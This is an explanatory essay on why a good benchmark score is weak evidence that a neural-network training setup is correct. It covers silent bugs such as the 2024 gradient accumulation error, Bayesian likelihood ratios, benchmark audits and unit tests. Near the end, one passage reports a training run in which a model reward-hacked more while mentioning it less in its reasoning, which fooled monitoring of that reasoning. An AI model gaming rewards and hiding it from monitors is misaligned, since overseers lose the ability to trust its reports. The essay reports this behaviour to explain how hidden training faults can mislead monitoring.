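# Why a good benchmark score is weak evidence that a training setup is correct

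## What a correct training setup is, and how one can be wrong without failing

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, and training is the procedure that sets them. A training setup is everything that determines what training computes: the data, the code, the settings and how the work is divided among machines. Developers usually judge the result by a benchmark, a fixed collection of test problems with a scoring rule. A mistake in the setup may lower the score only slightly, or not at all, because a network can often learn to compensate for it. So a good score, one that meets or exceeds the team's hopes, does not establish that the setup did what its builders intended.

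### What happens in a training run

A training run repeats one cycle many times. The program picks a batch of training examples and turns it into numbers. For a language model, these numbers stand for tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Because texts differ in length, the program fills up the shorter ones with padding, filler tokens that should not affect the result. In the forward pass, the network computes its predictions, a probability for every possible next token. The loss function compares the predictions with the true tokens and returns a single number, which is low when the network gave the true tokens high probability.

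Next the program computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight moved a little. The optimizer uses the gradient to shift all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, which completes one optimizer step. The program periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the optimizer's internal state. Evaluation runs a checkpoint on problems the network did not see in training to produce the score.

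The parts of a training setup follow from this cycle:

- the data pipeline, which selects, formats and shuffles examples and marks which tokens count towards the loss
- the model code, which defines the forward pass
- the loss, or in reinforcement learning the reward, a grade for the network's own attempts at a task
- the optimizer, with its schedule for how large the steps should be
- distributed execution, which divides the work among processors and combines their gradients
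- checkpointing, both saving and loading
- the configuration, the file of settings that ties the rest together

Evaluation code stands outside the setup. A fault there spoils the score and leaves the weights alone.

### Three claims behind one score

Someone who reports a good result tends to make three claims at once. The narrowest is that the code correctly implements its specification, which is the written or intended description of what the setup should compute. The other two are that the specification suits the purpose and that the trained model is useful.

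Either claim can be true without the other. A reward that counts words will produce a model that rambles even if the code is flawless, and a buggy setup can still produce a useful model. Calling a setup correct means asserting only the first claim, and a useful model is only indirect evidence for it. People bring in the second claim when they infer from a good score that the loss was the right one. That inference has the same weakness, since training with a different loss might have produced an equal or better score.

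### Why nobody can look up the right answer

A programmer can test a function that squares numbers by giving it 3 and checking that it returns 9. Software engineers call an independent way of knowing the right output an oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines the "test oracle problem" as the difficulty of telling correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour for a given input.

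The difficulty is severe for a training run as a whole, because nobody knows in advance what the final weights or the final score should be. A score of 71% may be the best that the data allow, or a bug may have lowered it from 74%. Jarma, Dall and colleagues (2026) explain in *Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow* that this follows from why people fit models in the first place. If they could write down the rule, they would write an ordinary algorithm instead. Randomness adds to the difficulty. As *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) points out, a learning system's outputs can change over time for the same inputs, so earlier outputs are not a reliable standard for checking later ones.

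Still, testers can detect some errors without knowing the correct output. Some oracles need no knowledge of the program's purpose. A crash is wrong in any program, and Barr and colleagues call this an implicit oracle. Other oracles are partial and rely on a known relation between outputs. A tester may not know the sine of 1.3 but can know that it must equal the sine of π − 1.3. Training setups also allow checks. The loss on two short sentences can be calculated independently, and some pairs of whole runs must agree even though nobody can say what either should produce.

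### Silent faults

The implicit oracle catches many mistakes on the first day. The mistakes it misses are silent faults, which depart from the specification without causing a crash or an error message. Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021), in *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks*, use nearly the same definition, and found 77 reproducible cases among 1,168 closed reports about Keras, a popular interface for building networks. In one case, a user trained a toy classifier to 100% accuracy, saved it, loaded it straight back and measured 50%. Tambon and colleagues attribute the drop to weights that changed on reloading. But although the drop was obvious, its cause is hard to identify, because the printed loss stayed at zero, which is hardly possible for a classifier that gets half its answers wrong. The accuracy measurement may have been broken instead.

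The user in that case had a symptom, but a training setup can also be wrong without showing one. In *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that neural network training "fails silently". He said that a misconfigured network raises an error only if its builder is lucky, and that most of the time it trains but works a bit worse.

Karpathy's first example concerns data augmentation, the practice of enlarging a dataset with altered copies of its images. Suppose a network is trained to classify cars in photographs as facing left or right. The pipeline mirrors half the training photographs, but the programmer forgets to swap their labels, so half the training examples are labelled wrongly. The network can learn to recognise mirrored photographs, for instance by their reversed lettering, and reverse its predictions only for those. The test photographs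 are not mirrored, so its predictions on them are unaffected and the score still looks good.

Other errors on Karpathy's list work similarly. A wrongly ordered array operation can mix information between the examples in a batch, and the network typically learns to ignore the information from other examples. If a programmer caps the loss by mistake instead of the size of the gradients, the worst-predicted examples no longer contribute to training, because a capped loss is flat and yields no gradient. An off-by-one error can include the token a language model has to predict in its input, which makes the training loss look better than it should. The list is based on one practitioner's experience and gives no counts, but later studies have counted silent faults in real runs.

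### A worked example: the gradient accumulation error

In October 2024, several of the most widely used training programs were found to have a silent bug in gradient accumulation, a technique for saving memory. When a large batch doesn't fit on a processor, the program splits it into micro-batches, computes a gradient for each in turn, adds the gradients up, and only then takes an optimizer step. The result should be the same as processing the whole batch at once, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients.

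The usual loss for a language model is a mean over tokens, but the programs mistakenly took the mean within each micro-batch and then averaged those means. Suppose one micro-batch has 10 tokens and a mean loss of 4.0, and another has 90 tokens and a mean loss of 2.0. The mean over all 100 tokens is (10 × 4.0 + 90 × 2.0) / 100 = 2.2, while the average of the two means is 3.0.

The error in the gradient matters more than the wrong figure in the log. Each token should have a weight of 1/100. In the faulty calculation, a token from the short micro-batch has a weight of 1/2 × 1/10 = 1/20, five times its proper weight, and a token from the long one has a weight of 1/2 × 1/90 = 1/180, about 0.56 times its proper weight. In general, a token's weight is off by a factor equal to the average number of tokens per micro-batch divided by the number in its own micro-batch. If all micro-batches have the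 same number of tokens, this factor is 1 and there is no error.

This explains how the fault could last. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) traces it to code for pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training. The averaging was harmless there because the pipeline packs texts together to make token counts equal. It became a fault when people reused the code for fine-tuning, the later stage in which a model learns from prompts and answers of uneven length.

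People noticed the error because training with gradient accumulation showed a higher loss than training without it, when the two should have matched. According to *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), a report from Unsloth, which makes fine-tuning software, a researcher had found the discrepancy in 2021 and Benjamin Marie rediscovered it in October 2024. Unsloth reproduced it by keeping the total batch at 16 examples and varying the micro-batch size from 1 to 16. Accumulating at higher numerical precision did not close the gap, which counted against the popular theory that rounding errors in the addition caused it. When Unsloth removed the division, so that each micro-batch contributed a plain sum, all the loss curves coincided, which showed that the fault was in the denominator.

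The error also changed the trained weights. Unsloth measured how far each run's weights were from those of the full-batch run. Rounding accounted for a distance of 0.0068, while the faulty runs were 0.0196 to 0.0286 away, and the distance grew with the number of micro-batches. Unsloth's proof that the faulty loss is always higher assumes that every text has the same total loss, so it does not hold in general. If the two losses in the example above are swapped, the correct mean is 3.8 and the faulty one is still 3.0. A check for this error should therefore look for a difference in either direction.

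Hugging Face, which maintains the Transformers library, published *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) a day after Unsloth's report. The fix is to add up the loss over all the micro-batches in a step and divide by their total number of non-padding tokens. A program that processes micro-batches one by one doesn't have that total when it starts. Zach Mueller, who worked on the repair, explains in *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* (2024) that the program instead fetches all the micro-batches for a step and counts their tokens before computing the loss. With that change, the losses with and without accumulation agreed to about five decimal places. Mueller adds that the same fault arises when several processors share a batch, since each counts only its own tokens, and that fixing it exactly requires an extra round of communication between them.

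A low score alone would have been a poor guide to any of this. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published recipe for fine-tuning, reports worse performance, but this was noticeable only in comparison with models from a different training program. Limozin and colleagues found that correcting the averaging alone in a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters raised its mean score over six benchmarks from 48.3 to 49.1. The spread between repeated runs was 0.8 to 0.9 points, and the corrected version scored slightly lower on two of the six benchmarks. Both versions contained a second, larger fault. With that fault also repaired, correcting the averaging raised the mean by 0.6 points. They also report that two popular frameworks, OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory, still had the averaging error in 2026.

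### A feature or a bug?

Not everyone agreed that this was an error. One commenter on Hacker News (in a thread mirrored by NHacker Next) called the old behaviour a feature because it gave every example equal weight, whereas the fix gave every token equal weight. Another objected that training with equal token weights maximises the probability of the data, while training without them raises some probabilities to fairly arbitrary powers. Daniel Han of Unsloth replied that full-batch training already weighted tokens equally, so the fix only made gradient accumulation match it.

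The commenter had a point about the principle. *Generative Representational Instruction Tuning* (2024) treats the weighting as a design decision and notes that instruction tuning commonly gives each example equal weight, which can help on some kinds of task. *Tulu 3* reports generally better results with equal weight per token on its early data mixtures. The question is still open in reinforcement learning. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) compares three ways of averaging and prefers one that gives equal weight to each complete attempt at a task, partly because training with equal token weights became unstable when a batch held many long failed attempts.

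But the old code did not implement equal weight per example either, except when each micro-batch held exactly one. Suppose that the 90-token micro-batch in the worked example consists of two answers of 45 tokens each. The three answers then have these shares of the loss average:

| Rule | 10-token answer | Each 45-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per token | 10% | 45% |
| Equal weight per answer | 33.3% | 33.3% |
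| Average of micro-batch means | 50% | 25% |

The last row matches neither rule, and it would change if the user bought a processor with more memory and chose larger micro-batches. Probably no one would intend that dependence.

Code can only be judged right or wrong against a specification. If the intention was to weight every token equally, the old code was wrong whenever token counts differed. If the intention was to weight every answer equally, the old code was right for micro-batches of one answer on a single processor and wrong for most other setups. The "fixed" code is also wrong under that specification. If the intention was to do whatever the library does, no result could count as a fault, so calling the setup correct would mean nothing.

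A team can state its intention in one sentence, such as "Within an optimizer step, every non-padding answer token has equal weight, however the step is divided into micro-batches and processors." Some software now has a setting for this choice. In the training service Fireworks, for example, the named setting is per token for supervised fine-tuning and per pair for training on preferences between two answers. The weighting rule and its independence from how the step is divided need different checks. Comparing runs with and without accumulation tests only the independence, so code that weights tokens equally will pass even if the team wanted equal weight per answer. To test the weighting rule, someone has to calculate the loss by hand for two answers of unequal length and check that the program returns the same number.

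## How much a good score should raise confidence

A good score is some evidence that a training setup is correct, and Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much. The calculation is simplest with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds measure how confident the team was that the setup was correct before it saw the score, and the posterior odds measure how confident it should be afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the score if the setup is correct divided by its probability if the setup is faulty.

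Suppose a team has just written a training program and thinks there is a 50% chance that it has a fault, so the prior odds that the setup is correct are 1 to 1. Suppose too that a correct setup would get a good score 90% of the time and a faulty one 50% of the time. (These figures are illustrative, and a real team would have to supply its own.) The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, so the posterior odds are 1.8 to 1. A good score therefore raises the team's confidence that the setup is correct from 50% to 1.8 / 2.8, or about 64%.

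Changing one input at a time gives these results:

| Case | Confidence before | Correct setup scores well | Faulty setup scores well | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 50% | 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 64% |
| More doubtful team | 20% | 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 31% |
| More trusting team | 80% | 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 88% |
| Correct setups always score well | 50% | 100% | 50% | 2.0 | 67% |
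| Faulty setups usually score well | 50% | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 53% |
| Faulty setups rarely score well | 50% | 90% | 10% | 9.0 | 90% |

The likelihood ratio depends mostly on how often faulty setups score well. Cutting that rate from 50% to 10% raises confidence by 26 percentage points, while making every correct setup score well raises it by about 2. If half of all faulty setups score well, the ratio cannot exceed 2, even if every correct setup scores well.

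Confidence after a good score also depends on how likely the setup was to be correct beforehand. A program that has already trained ten sound models, and has had only one line changed since, is much more likely to be correct than a new one. A good score may then seem to have shown that the program is correct, when most of the confidence came from its earlier record.

The 50% for faulty setups is also an average over different kinds of fault. Suppose half of the possible faults wreck training, so that only 5% of setups with one of them score well. The other half are hidden faults, which barely affect the score, and 95% of setups with one of those score well. Before running the benchmark, the team gives 50% to a correct setup, 25% to a wrecking fault and 25% to a hidden one. After a good score, these become 64%, 2% and 34%. The score nearly rules out a wrecking fault, but it makes a hidden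 fault more likely than before. Running a similar benchmark won't help, because a setup with a hidden fault will probably do well on that one too. This is one reason a team can't simply multiply the ratios from several checks.

### Severe tests

The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo argues in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018) that data support a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, one it would probably have failed if it were false. Mayo criticizes Bayesian statistics and does not assign prior probabilities to claims, but for a benchmark score both approaches depend on the same quantity, the chance that a faulty setup would have scored well anyway. In the starting example that chance is 50%, so the benchmark is no better than a coin toss at catching a faulty setup.

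A hard benchmark can still be a lenient test of the training code if a model from a faulty setup does nearly as well as one from a correct setup. How severe the test is also depends on the error. Any benchmark is a fairly severe test of whether the program loaded trained weights instead of random numbers, but it may barely test whether every answer token had equal weight in the loss.

### Why faulty setups score well so often

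Two runs of the same setup rarely end with the same score. A training program uses random numbers to set the initial weights and shuffle the data. A starting number called the seed determines those random numbers, so a new seed gives a somewhat different model. Some variation remains even with a fixed seed, because processors working in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pham and colleagues (2020) saw identical runs with fixed seeds differ by up to 2.9 points of accuracy. Typical differences are smaller, but many faults also lower accuracy by less than 2.9 points.

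Correcting the gradient accumulation error alone raised Limozin and colleagues' score by 0.8 points, about as much as the spread between their repeated runs. If we treat that spread as a standard deviation of 0.85 points, and a team sets a pass mark that a correct setup clears 90% of the time, a setup with the error clears it about 63% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 1.4, so a pass raises confidence in the setup from 50% to 59%. The team would have to train about nine models with each version for the difference in average score to be twice its standard error. It would also have to suspect the error already, because otherwise it would have no corrected version to compare.

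The benchmark also adds noise. If a model can solve 70% of problems of a certain type, its score on 500 of them has a standard error of about 2 points from the choice of problems alone.

Other faults affect behavior that the benchmark doesn't test. Wen and colleagues found a data pipeline for the language model GLM-5.3-Flash that left the token ending each reply out of the loss, so the model was not trained to stop. This fault would not change the result of a multiple-choice benchmark that scores only the first letter of an answer. In fine-tuning, much of the ability a benchmark measures may also come from pretraining, and some language models have improved on mathematics benchmarks even when the reward was random.

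Tuning the learning rate can completely hide a fault. Suppose a mistake makes the loss 8 times too small. Every gradient is then 8 times too small, and the simplest optimizer, which moves each weight by the learning rate times the gradient, takes steps that are 8 times too short. A team that tries a range of learning rates will settle on one about 8 times as high, and training will go as it would have without the mistake. If someone later fixes the loss but keeps the learning rate, the steps will be 8 times too long and the score will probably fall, making the fix look like a mistake.

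Teams also check their code for faults only after a bad score, so they fix the faults that lower the score and leave in those that raise it or don't affect it. By the time the score is good, most of the remaining faults are ones that can't be detected from the score.

Repeated attempts have a similar effect even if nobody repairs anything. Suppose the team changes the seed or a few settings after each bad score and tries up to three times. If the attempts are independent, a faulty setup with a 50% chance of a good score each time has an 87.5% chance of getting at least one, and a correct setup has a 99.9% chance. The ratio drops from 1.8 to 1.14, so the good score raises confidence only to 53%, and a reader who sees only the final score will overrate it.

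Even an obvious symptom can go unnoticed if nobody has written down the expected value. Wen and colleagues, who built the Plumbline validation system at Amazon, describe such a case with gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. Each of its layers contains 32 small networks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The program that loaded the model transposed one matrix in every expert, swapping its rows and columns. These matrices are square, so transposing them didn't change their shape, and no shape check failed.

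Training then started at a loss of 17.08, where a correct load gives 1.48. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true token, so 1.48 corresponds to a typical probability of 23% and 17.08 to about 1 in 26 million. Guessing evenly among 200,000 tokens, roughly this model's vocabulary, would give a loss of 12.2, so the damaged model was doing much worse than blind guessing. But its loss fell during training, and the run passed Plumbline's run-level checks, which tested whether training was stable but not whether the loss had the right value. Wen and colleagues found the fault by reading the loading code.

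At least 16 of the 32 silent faults they found were in runs that passed those run-level checks, so the false pass rate was at least one half, close to the figure in the starting example. This is only weak support for that figure, because the checks tested stability rather than a benchmark score, and the 32 faults include only those that somebody found.

### When the benchmark itself is wrong

So far, the calculation has assumed that the benchmark works. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it is broken in a way that gives any model a good score. A correct setup then scores well 92% of the time and a faulty one 60% of the time. The ratio falls from 1.8 to 1.5, and the team's confidence that its setup is correct drops only slightly, from 64% to 61%. Two audits from 2026 suggest that the drop can be much larger in practice.

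MassSpecGym is a benchmark for identifying molecules from their mass spectra, the patterns of masses that an instrument records when it breaks molecules into fragments. *MassSpecGym in the Wild* (Liu, Bushuiev and colleagues, 2026) examined the benchmark's first year of use and found problems with the evaluation in at least 18 of the 26 papers that reported results on it.

In one of the benchmark's tasks, a model receives a spectrum and has to pick the right molecule from a list of candidates. The right answers came from laboratory databases with their own notation conventions, while the wrong ones had all been standardised by a program. A model could therefore recognise the right answer by how it was written. Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on the notation alone, without any spectra, and it ranked the right molecule first 99.66% of the time. When they standardised all the candidates,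 it did so 8.20% of the time, against 3.06% for random choice. The same change lowered the accuracy of two systems that did use the spectra, from 82.41% to 6.70% and from 63.89% to 7.60%.

The best valid method on that task reached 40.31%, so a score of 82% should make a team less confident in its setup. If a correct setup had a 1% chance of scoring that high and a faulty one had a 10% chance, the likelihood ratio would be 0.1, and confidence that the setup is correct would fall from 50% to about 9%. A higher score is better evidence only up to the level that a correct setup could plausibly reach.

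A separate fault was in MIST, a network that converts spectra into descriptions of molecules and that several teams had built into their own systems. MIST's attention code, which sets how much weight each part of the input gets, should have excluded padding. Instead, it added 1 to the padding's attention scores, which multiplies the padding's weight by about 2.7 before the weights are scaled to sum to one. With one widely reused copy of MIST, a molecule-generating system's first guess was right 10.73% of the time when it processed spectra one at a time, without padding, and 31.75% of the time in batches of 24. Batch size should not affect the answers. The padding error probably doesn't fully explain the inflated result, because Liu and colleagues could not reproduce it from the documented training recipe and saw signs that test data had leaked into training. With a corrected and freshly trained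 MIST, the system's first guess was right 3.29% of the time.

They also found that teams computed the same metrics with different settings, and that these differences could reorder a leaderboard even if no model's predictions changed. But their corrections to the molecule-generation scores left the order of the methods largely unchanged. For that task, the faults seem to have distorted the size of the reported gains more than the ranking.

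In the other audit, *Faster and Better?*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) noticed that some methods for speeding up a robot's control network scored higher than the original network. This was odd, because the methods only approximate the original's calculations. The team found 22 bugs in seven simulated benchmarks. In one task, the robot was told to turn on a stove, but the code that judged success required the stove to be off.

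On one group of tasks, fixing the bugs raised the original network's success rate from 0.4% to 53.2% and moved it from last place to first. The differences behind that change in rank were small, since all four methods scored 0.4% or 0.6% before the fixes and between 52.2% and 53.2% afterwards. The firm finding is that the tasks had been almost impossible to pass before the fixes. On another task, the original network went from 3 points behind one of the faster methods to 6 points ahead. The rates for that task are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 attempts per method and a standard error of about 5 points on each rate, so chance may account for part of the reversal.

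### When a score is strong evidence

A score is strong evidence when a faulty setup would probably not have produced it. A team can get this kind of evidence by making a precise prediction before the run. Suppose a team is repeating a published recipe and expects a score between 71% and 72%. If faults would scatter the score evenly over a range of 20 points, only 5% of faulty setups would land in that window by luck. If 90% of correct setups land there, a score in the window is 18 times as likely from a correct setup as from a faulty one, and it raises confidence from 50% to about 95%. Many more faulty setups would have met a target of "at least 65%". The prediction has to come before the run because, once a result of 69% is in, somebody can usually think of a reason to have expected it.

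A narrow range of expected results is useful only if correct runs reliably fall within it, so the noise has to be small. Benchmark scores are often too noisy for this, but training loss can be much less noisy. In one case from Wen and colleagues, repeated uninterrupted runs of GLM-5.3-Flash had losses within 0.02% of each other. A run that stopped and resumed from a checkpoint differed by up to 3.7%, because the optimizer's step count was not restored with the rest of its state. That gap was 185 times the noise, but it would have meant little if repeated runs had differed by 3%.

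The team can also pick a task that the fault would ruin. Karpathy's car classifier, with its unswapped labels, does well on ordinary test photographs but would get nearly every mirrored one wrong, so a high score on mirrored photographs would be strong evidence that the labels were right. Liu and colleagues recommend a similar test for molecules, replacing every spectrum with a constant and confirming that the score drops. But somebody has to think of the fault before they can design such a test.

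### Why a bad score is stronger evidence

In the starting example, a correct setup scores badly 10% of the time and a faulty one 50% of the time. A bad score therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, which lowers the team's confidence from 50% to 17%. That is a drop of 33 percentage points, whereas a good score raises confidence by only 14.

Before the run, the team's confidence must equal the average of its possible confidence levels afterward, weighted by how likely each result is. Otherwise, the team could change its mind without waiting for the result. In the example, good scores occur 70% of the time and bad ones 30%, so a bad score must lower confidence by more than a good score raises it.

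A good score shifts confidence more than a bad one when success is rare. If a correct setup would reach an ambitious target 30% of the time and a faulty one 10%, a good score raises confidence that the setup is correct from 50% to 75%, while a bad score lowers it only to 44%. The bad score may just reflect a poor idea implemented in sound code. A bad score is the strongest evidence of faulty code when the method is already known to work, as with an established recipe on familiar data.

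### Does a fault matter if the score is good?

A fault that leaves the score intact is mostly harmless if the model's users are satisfied with it and use it only for the task it was tested on. For example, a company might want a model to sort customer complaints, and test it on several thousand recent ones drawn at random from those it will have to sort. The score then already reflects the combined effect of any faults in the setup on that work. Looking for the faults takes time that could go into collecting better data, and repairs can introduce new bugs.

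But the argument holds only if no fault lowered the score, and a fault could have lowered even a good score. To learn by how much, the company would have to find the fault, fix it and train again, which the argument was supposed to make unnecessary. The argument also holds only if the company uses the model exactly as it did in testing.

Networks are often used under conditions that differ from those in the benchmark. One of the simulators that Chen and colleagues examined gave a hammer a mass of 1 gram, where a real one has about 600. The original control network succeeded at a hammering task 79% of the time with the light hammer, but 27% of the time when they corrected the mass without retraining the network. Chen and colleagues count this as a limitation of the benchmark's design, not a bug, but in either case a good score in the simulator may not carry over to real conditions. The simulator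 also supplies the demonstrations from which networks learn, so a wrong mass can affect both training and testing, and readers can't detect the error from the score.

Scaling up can make a harmless fault serious. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Wen and colleagues found that when the program split each layer across 8 processors, certain weights received 8 times their proper gradient because the program summed the gradient across processors twice. On a single processor, the extra sum changes nothing. A team that tested its code on one processor would get a sound model and a deserved good score, but the fault would take effect once the team started the expensive run with layers split across processors.

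Researchers have another reason to care, because they usually want to know why a score went up. On one task in the robot audit, a faster method led the original network by 21 points with an unrealistically light fan but trailed it by 5 points with a realistic one. Anyone who credited the lead to the faster method would have been wrong, because it came from an error in the simulator. MIST scores could be misread in the same way. Several teams working on the part of the system that generates molecules reused the problematic copy, and their inflated scores were due in good part to what they had reused.

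A fault can also change behaviour that nobody scores. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning the reward in a way that the task's designers did not intend. The run was small and not part of any production model. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the talk of hacking stayed roughly constant,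 which is good evidence that the misplaced penalty caused the decline.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of hacks the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled. A team that monitored the run by counting how often the model wrote about shortcuts would have seen what looked like a large improvement.

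## Unit tests for the loss, the model and the data

A team that wants better evidence than a score can start with unit tests. A unit test runs one small part of a program on an input for which the tester knows the right output, or at least some property of it. In *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs*, Ben Braiek and Khomh (2022) recommend testing such properties instead of judging a training program by its accuracy.

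It makes sense to test the loss first, because a wrong loss makes most later results hard to interpret, and then to test the gradients, the model and the data. Most of these tests take seconds. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) describes a tool for PyTorch, a widely used library for building and training neural networks. The tool runs up to 18 checks on a single batch, with a median time of one second over 103 models.

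### The loss

An untrained classifier's random weights contain no information about its C classes, so it should give each one a probability of about 1/C. Its loss, the negative logarithm of the true class's probability, should therefore start near −ln(1/C) = ln C, which is 2.303 for 10 classes and 10.82 for a language model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Checking this takes one forward pass through the untrained network.

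A starting loss slightly above ln C is normal. A network computes a score for each class, called a logit. To turn the logits into probabilities, softmax exponentiates them and divides each result by the sum of the results. If there are many classes and the logits vary randomly with a standard deviation of s, the loss is about ln C + s²/2. A standard deviation of 1 would give the language model a starting loss of about 11.3.

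A much higher starting loss usually means that the last layer's initial weights are too large, which makes the network confident before it has learned anything. Gwardys measured starting losses of 2 to 6 times ln C in 10-class versions of two well-known image classifiers, EfficientNet and MNASNet, and considers this a questionable default, not a bug. Some wrong values have other recognisable causes. A loss of 73.7 with 10 classes and 32 examples is 32 × 2.303, so the code has summed over the batch instead of averaging. If a language model starts at 8.66, its batch may be 20% padding, which the code leaves out of the sum of losses but includes in the count of tokens.

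For a pretrained network, the expected value in this check is instead the model's known loss on similar text. Comparing against that loss would have exposed the transposed matrices in gpt-oss-20b.

Checking the starting loss cannot reveal wrong labels, however, because a network that gives every class the same probability has a loss of ln C whether the labels are right, shuffled or all identical. The check also misses a second softmax. PyTorch's standard classification loss applies softmax itself, but programmers sometimes apply it beforehand as well. An untrained network with 10 classes still starts at a loss of 2.303, but the loss function now treats probabilities as logits. Even a perfect prediction then counts as a probability of only e/(e + 9), or 23%, so the loss cannot fall below 1.46. Gwardys reproduced this fault from a question on Stack Overflow and notes that it only slows training.

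A test with made-up logits catches the extra softmax. The tester passes a logit of 20 for one class and 0 for the other nine through the model's output step and the loss. The loss should be almost exactly 0 if the label is the class with the logit of 20, and almost exactly 20 if it is another class. With the extra softmax, the losses are 1.46 and 2.46.

The last test of the loss compares one large batch with the same data in pieces. The tester computes the loss and the gradients for, say, eight texts at once, then splits the batch into two, four and eight pieces and combines their results as the training program would. All the results should agree up to rounding. A mismatch points to averaging the loss within each piece, as in the gradient accumulation error. The texts must differ in length, or the faulty code will pass. The tester also has to switch off dropout, which randomly disables parts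 of the network during training and would make the results differ even if the code were correct.

### The gradients

PyTorch and similar libraries derive gradients automatically, so this test is mainly for gradients that a programmer wrote by hand, often for speed. A wrong gradient may still point roughly downhill. Gwardys wrote a small program whose hand-written gradient lacked a factor, and the program still reduced its loss on a single batch by at least 10%.

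The test estimates the gradient without using the gradient code. It moves the input a small step h in each direction and measures how much the output changes:

(f(x + h) − f(x − h)) / 2h

A central finite difference estimates a derivative from points on either side of the input, and a test can compare that estimate with the coded derivative. For f(x) = x³ at x = 2 with a step of 0.01, the estimate is (2.01³ − 1.99³) / 0.02 = (8.120601 − 7.880599) / 0.02 = 12.0001. The correct derivative, 3x², gives 12. If the programmer had typed 2x², the code would return 8 and the test would clearly fail. Stepping in only one direction gives a less accurate estimate, 12.0601.

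For this function, the central difference has an error of h² before rounding. A smaller step reduces that error but also brings the two outputs closer together, so rounding distorts their difference more. In single precision, which keeps about 7 significant digits, a step of 0.00001 can put the estimate off by about 0.1. In double precision, with about 16 digits, the same step gives an error of less than a billionth. Gwardys's tool therefore runs this check on a double-precision copy of the model.

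A tolerance is easier to choose for the relative difference, which is the difference between the two gradients divided by the larger of them. In the example, it is 0.000008 for the correct rule and 0.33 for the wrong one, so a tolerance of 0.0001 separates them. With double precision and a smaller step, a tester can often require agreement to one part in a million, which would also expose much subtler mistakes. Gradients close to zero also need an absolute tolerance, because their relative difference can be large even when the rule is correct.

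One test point is not enough, because a faulty rule that returned x³ would pass at x = 3, where x³ and 3x² are both 27. A correct gradient can also fail if the function has a kink between the two points where the check evaluates it. The ReLU function, for example, returns 0 for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. At x = 0.001 its gradient is 1, but a step of 0.01 crosses the kink and gives an estimate of 0.011 / 0.02 = 0.55. Using a smaller step or a different point fixes this.

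Checking the gradient for a million weights one at a time would take two million forward passes. A faster test moves all the weights in a layer at once, in a random direction, and compares the change in the loss with the change calculated from the coded gradient. Running this test once per layer also narrows down where a fault is. Neither test can find a fault in the loss itself, because the correct gradient of a wrong loss will pass.

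### The model

The model tests need one batch, and most of them compare two outputs that should be equal or should differ.

| What to compute | Expected result | Likely fault if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the loss for every trainable weight array | Present, and not all zeros | The forward pass never uses the layer, or the code cuts off its gradient |
| Weights before and after one optimizer step | Trainable weights change, frozen ones do not | The optimizer has the wrong list of weights, or freezing did not work |
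| Output before and after altering one input | Output changes | The code drops or overwrites that input |
| Output for a text alone and with padding added | Same output for the real tokens | The padding mask is missing or wrong |
| A language model's predictions at tokens 1 to 6, before and after altering token 7 | No change | The model can see the tokens it should predict |
| Two passes over one batch in evaluation mode | Identical outputs | Dropout is still active |
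| Output for one example before and after replacing another in its batch | No change | The code mixes examples |

The first two tests are necessary because a network with a disconnected layer can still train and converge, though it may lack the capacity to become accurate (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2019, *TFCheck*). The optimizer can also leave a layer untrained. Suppose a programmer creates the optimizer and then replaces the network's last layer to suit a new task. The new layer receives gradients, but the optimizer still lists the old layer, so the new one keeps its random weights.

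A missing gradient is more suspicious than a gradient of zero, because designers often start some layers at zero on purpose. If the output is b × a × x and b starts at 0, the gradient for a is b × x, which is also 0. After one step b is no longer 0 and a starts to learn, so repeating the test after a step or two avoids a false alarm. Weight decay can cause the opposite error. It shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight whose gradient is always zero still changes and appears to be learning.

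A tester who has no loss function yet might add up the model's outputs and take the gradient of the total. If the outputs are probabilities, the total is always 1, so every gradient is zero and the whole network appears disconnected. Gwardys's tool avoids this by multiplying each output by a fixed random number before adding them up.

The tester should write the list of trainable weights by hand, from the specification. Gwardys reproduced a real fault in a program that adapted a pretrained network to a new task. The programmer had mistakenly frozen the new last layer along with the old ones. A test that took its list of trainable weights from the program, and checked only those, would have passed because the last layer would not have been on the list.

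Mask tests also find real faults. Among models not used to develop the tool, Gwardys found three in Hugging Face's Transformers library (YOSO, MRA and CPM-Ant) whose outputs did not depend on the padding mask, so padding could change their predictions. The padding test in the table would also have exposed the MIST fault, where a system's answers depended on the batch size.

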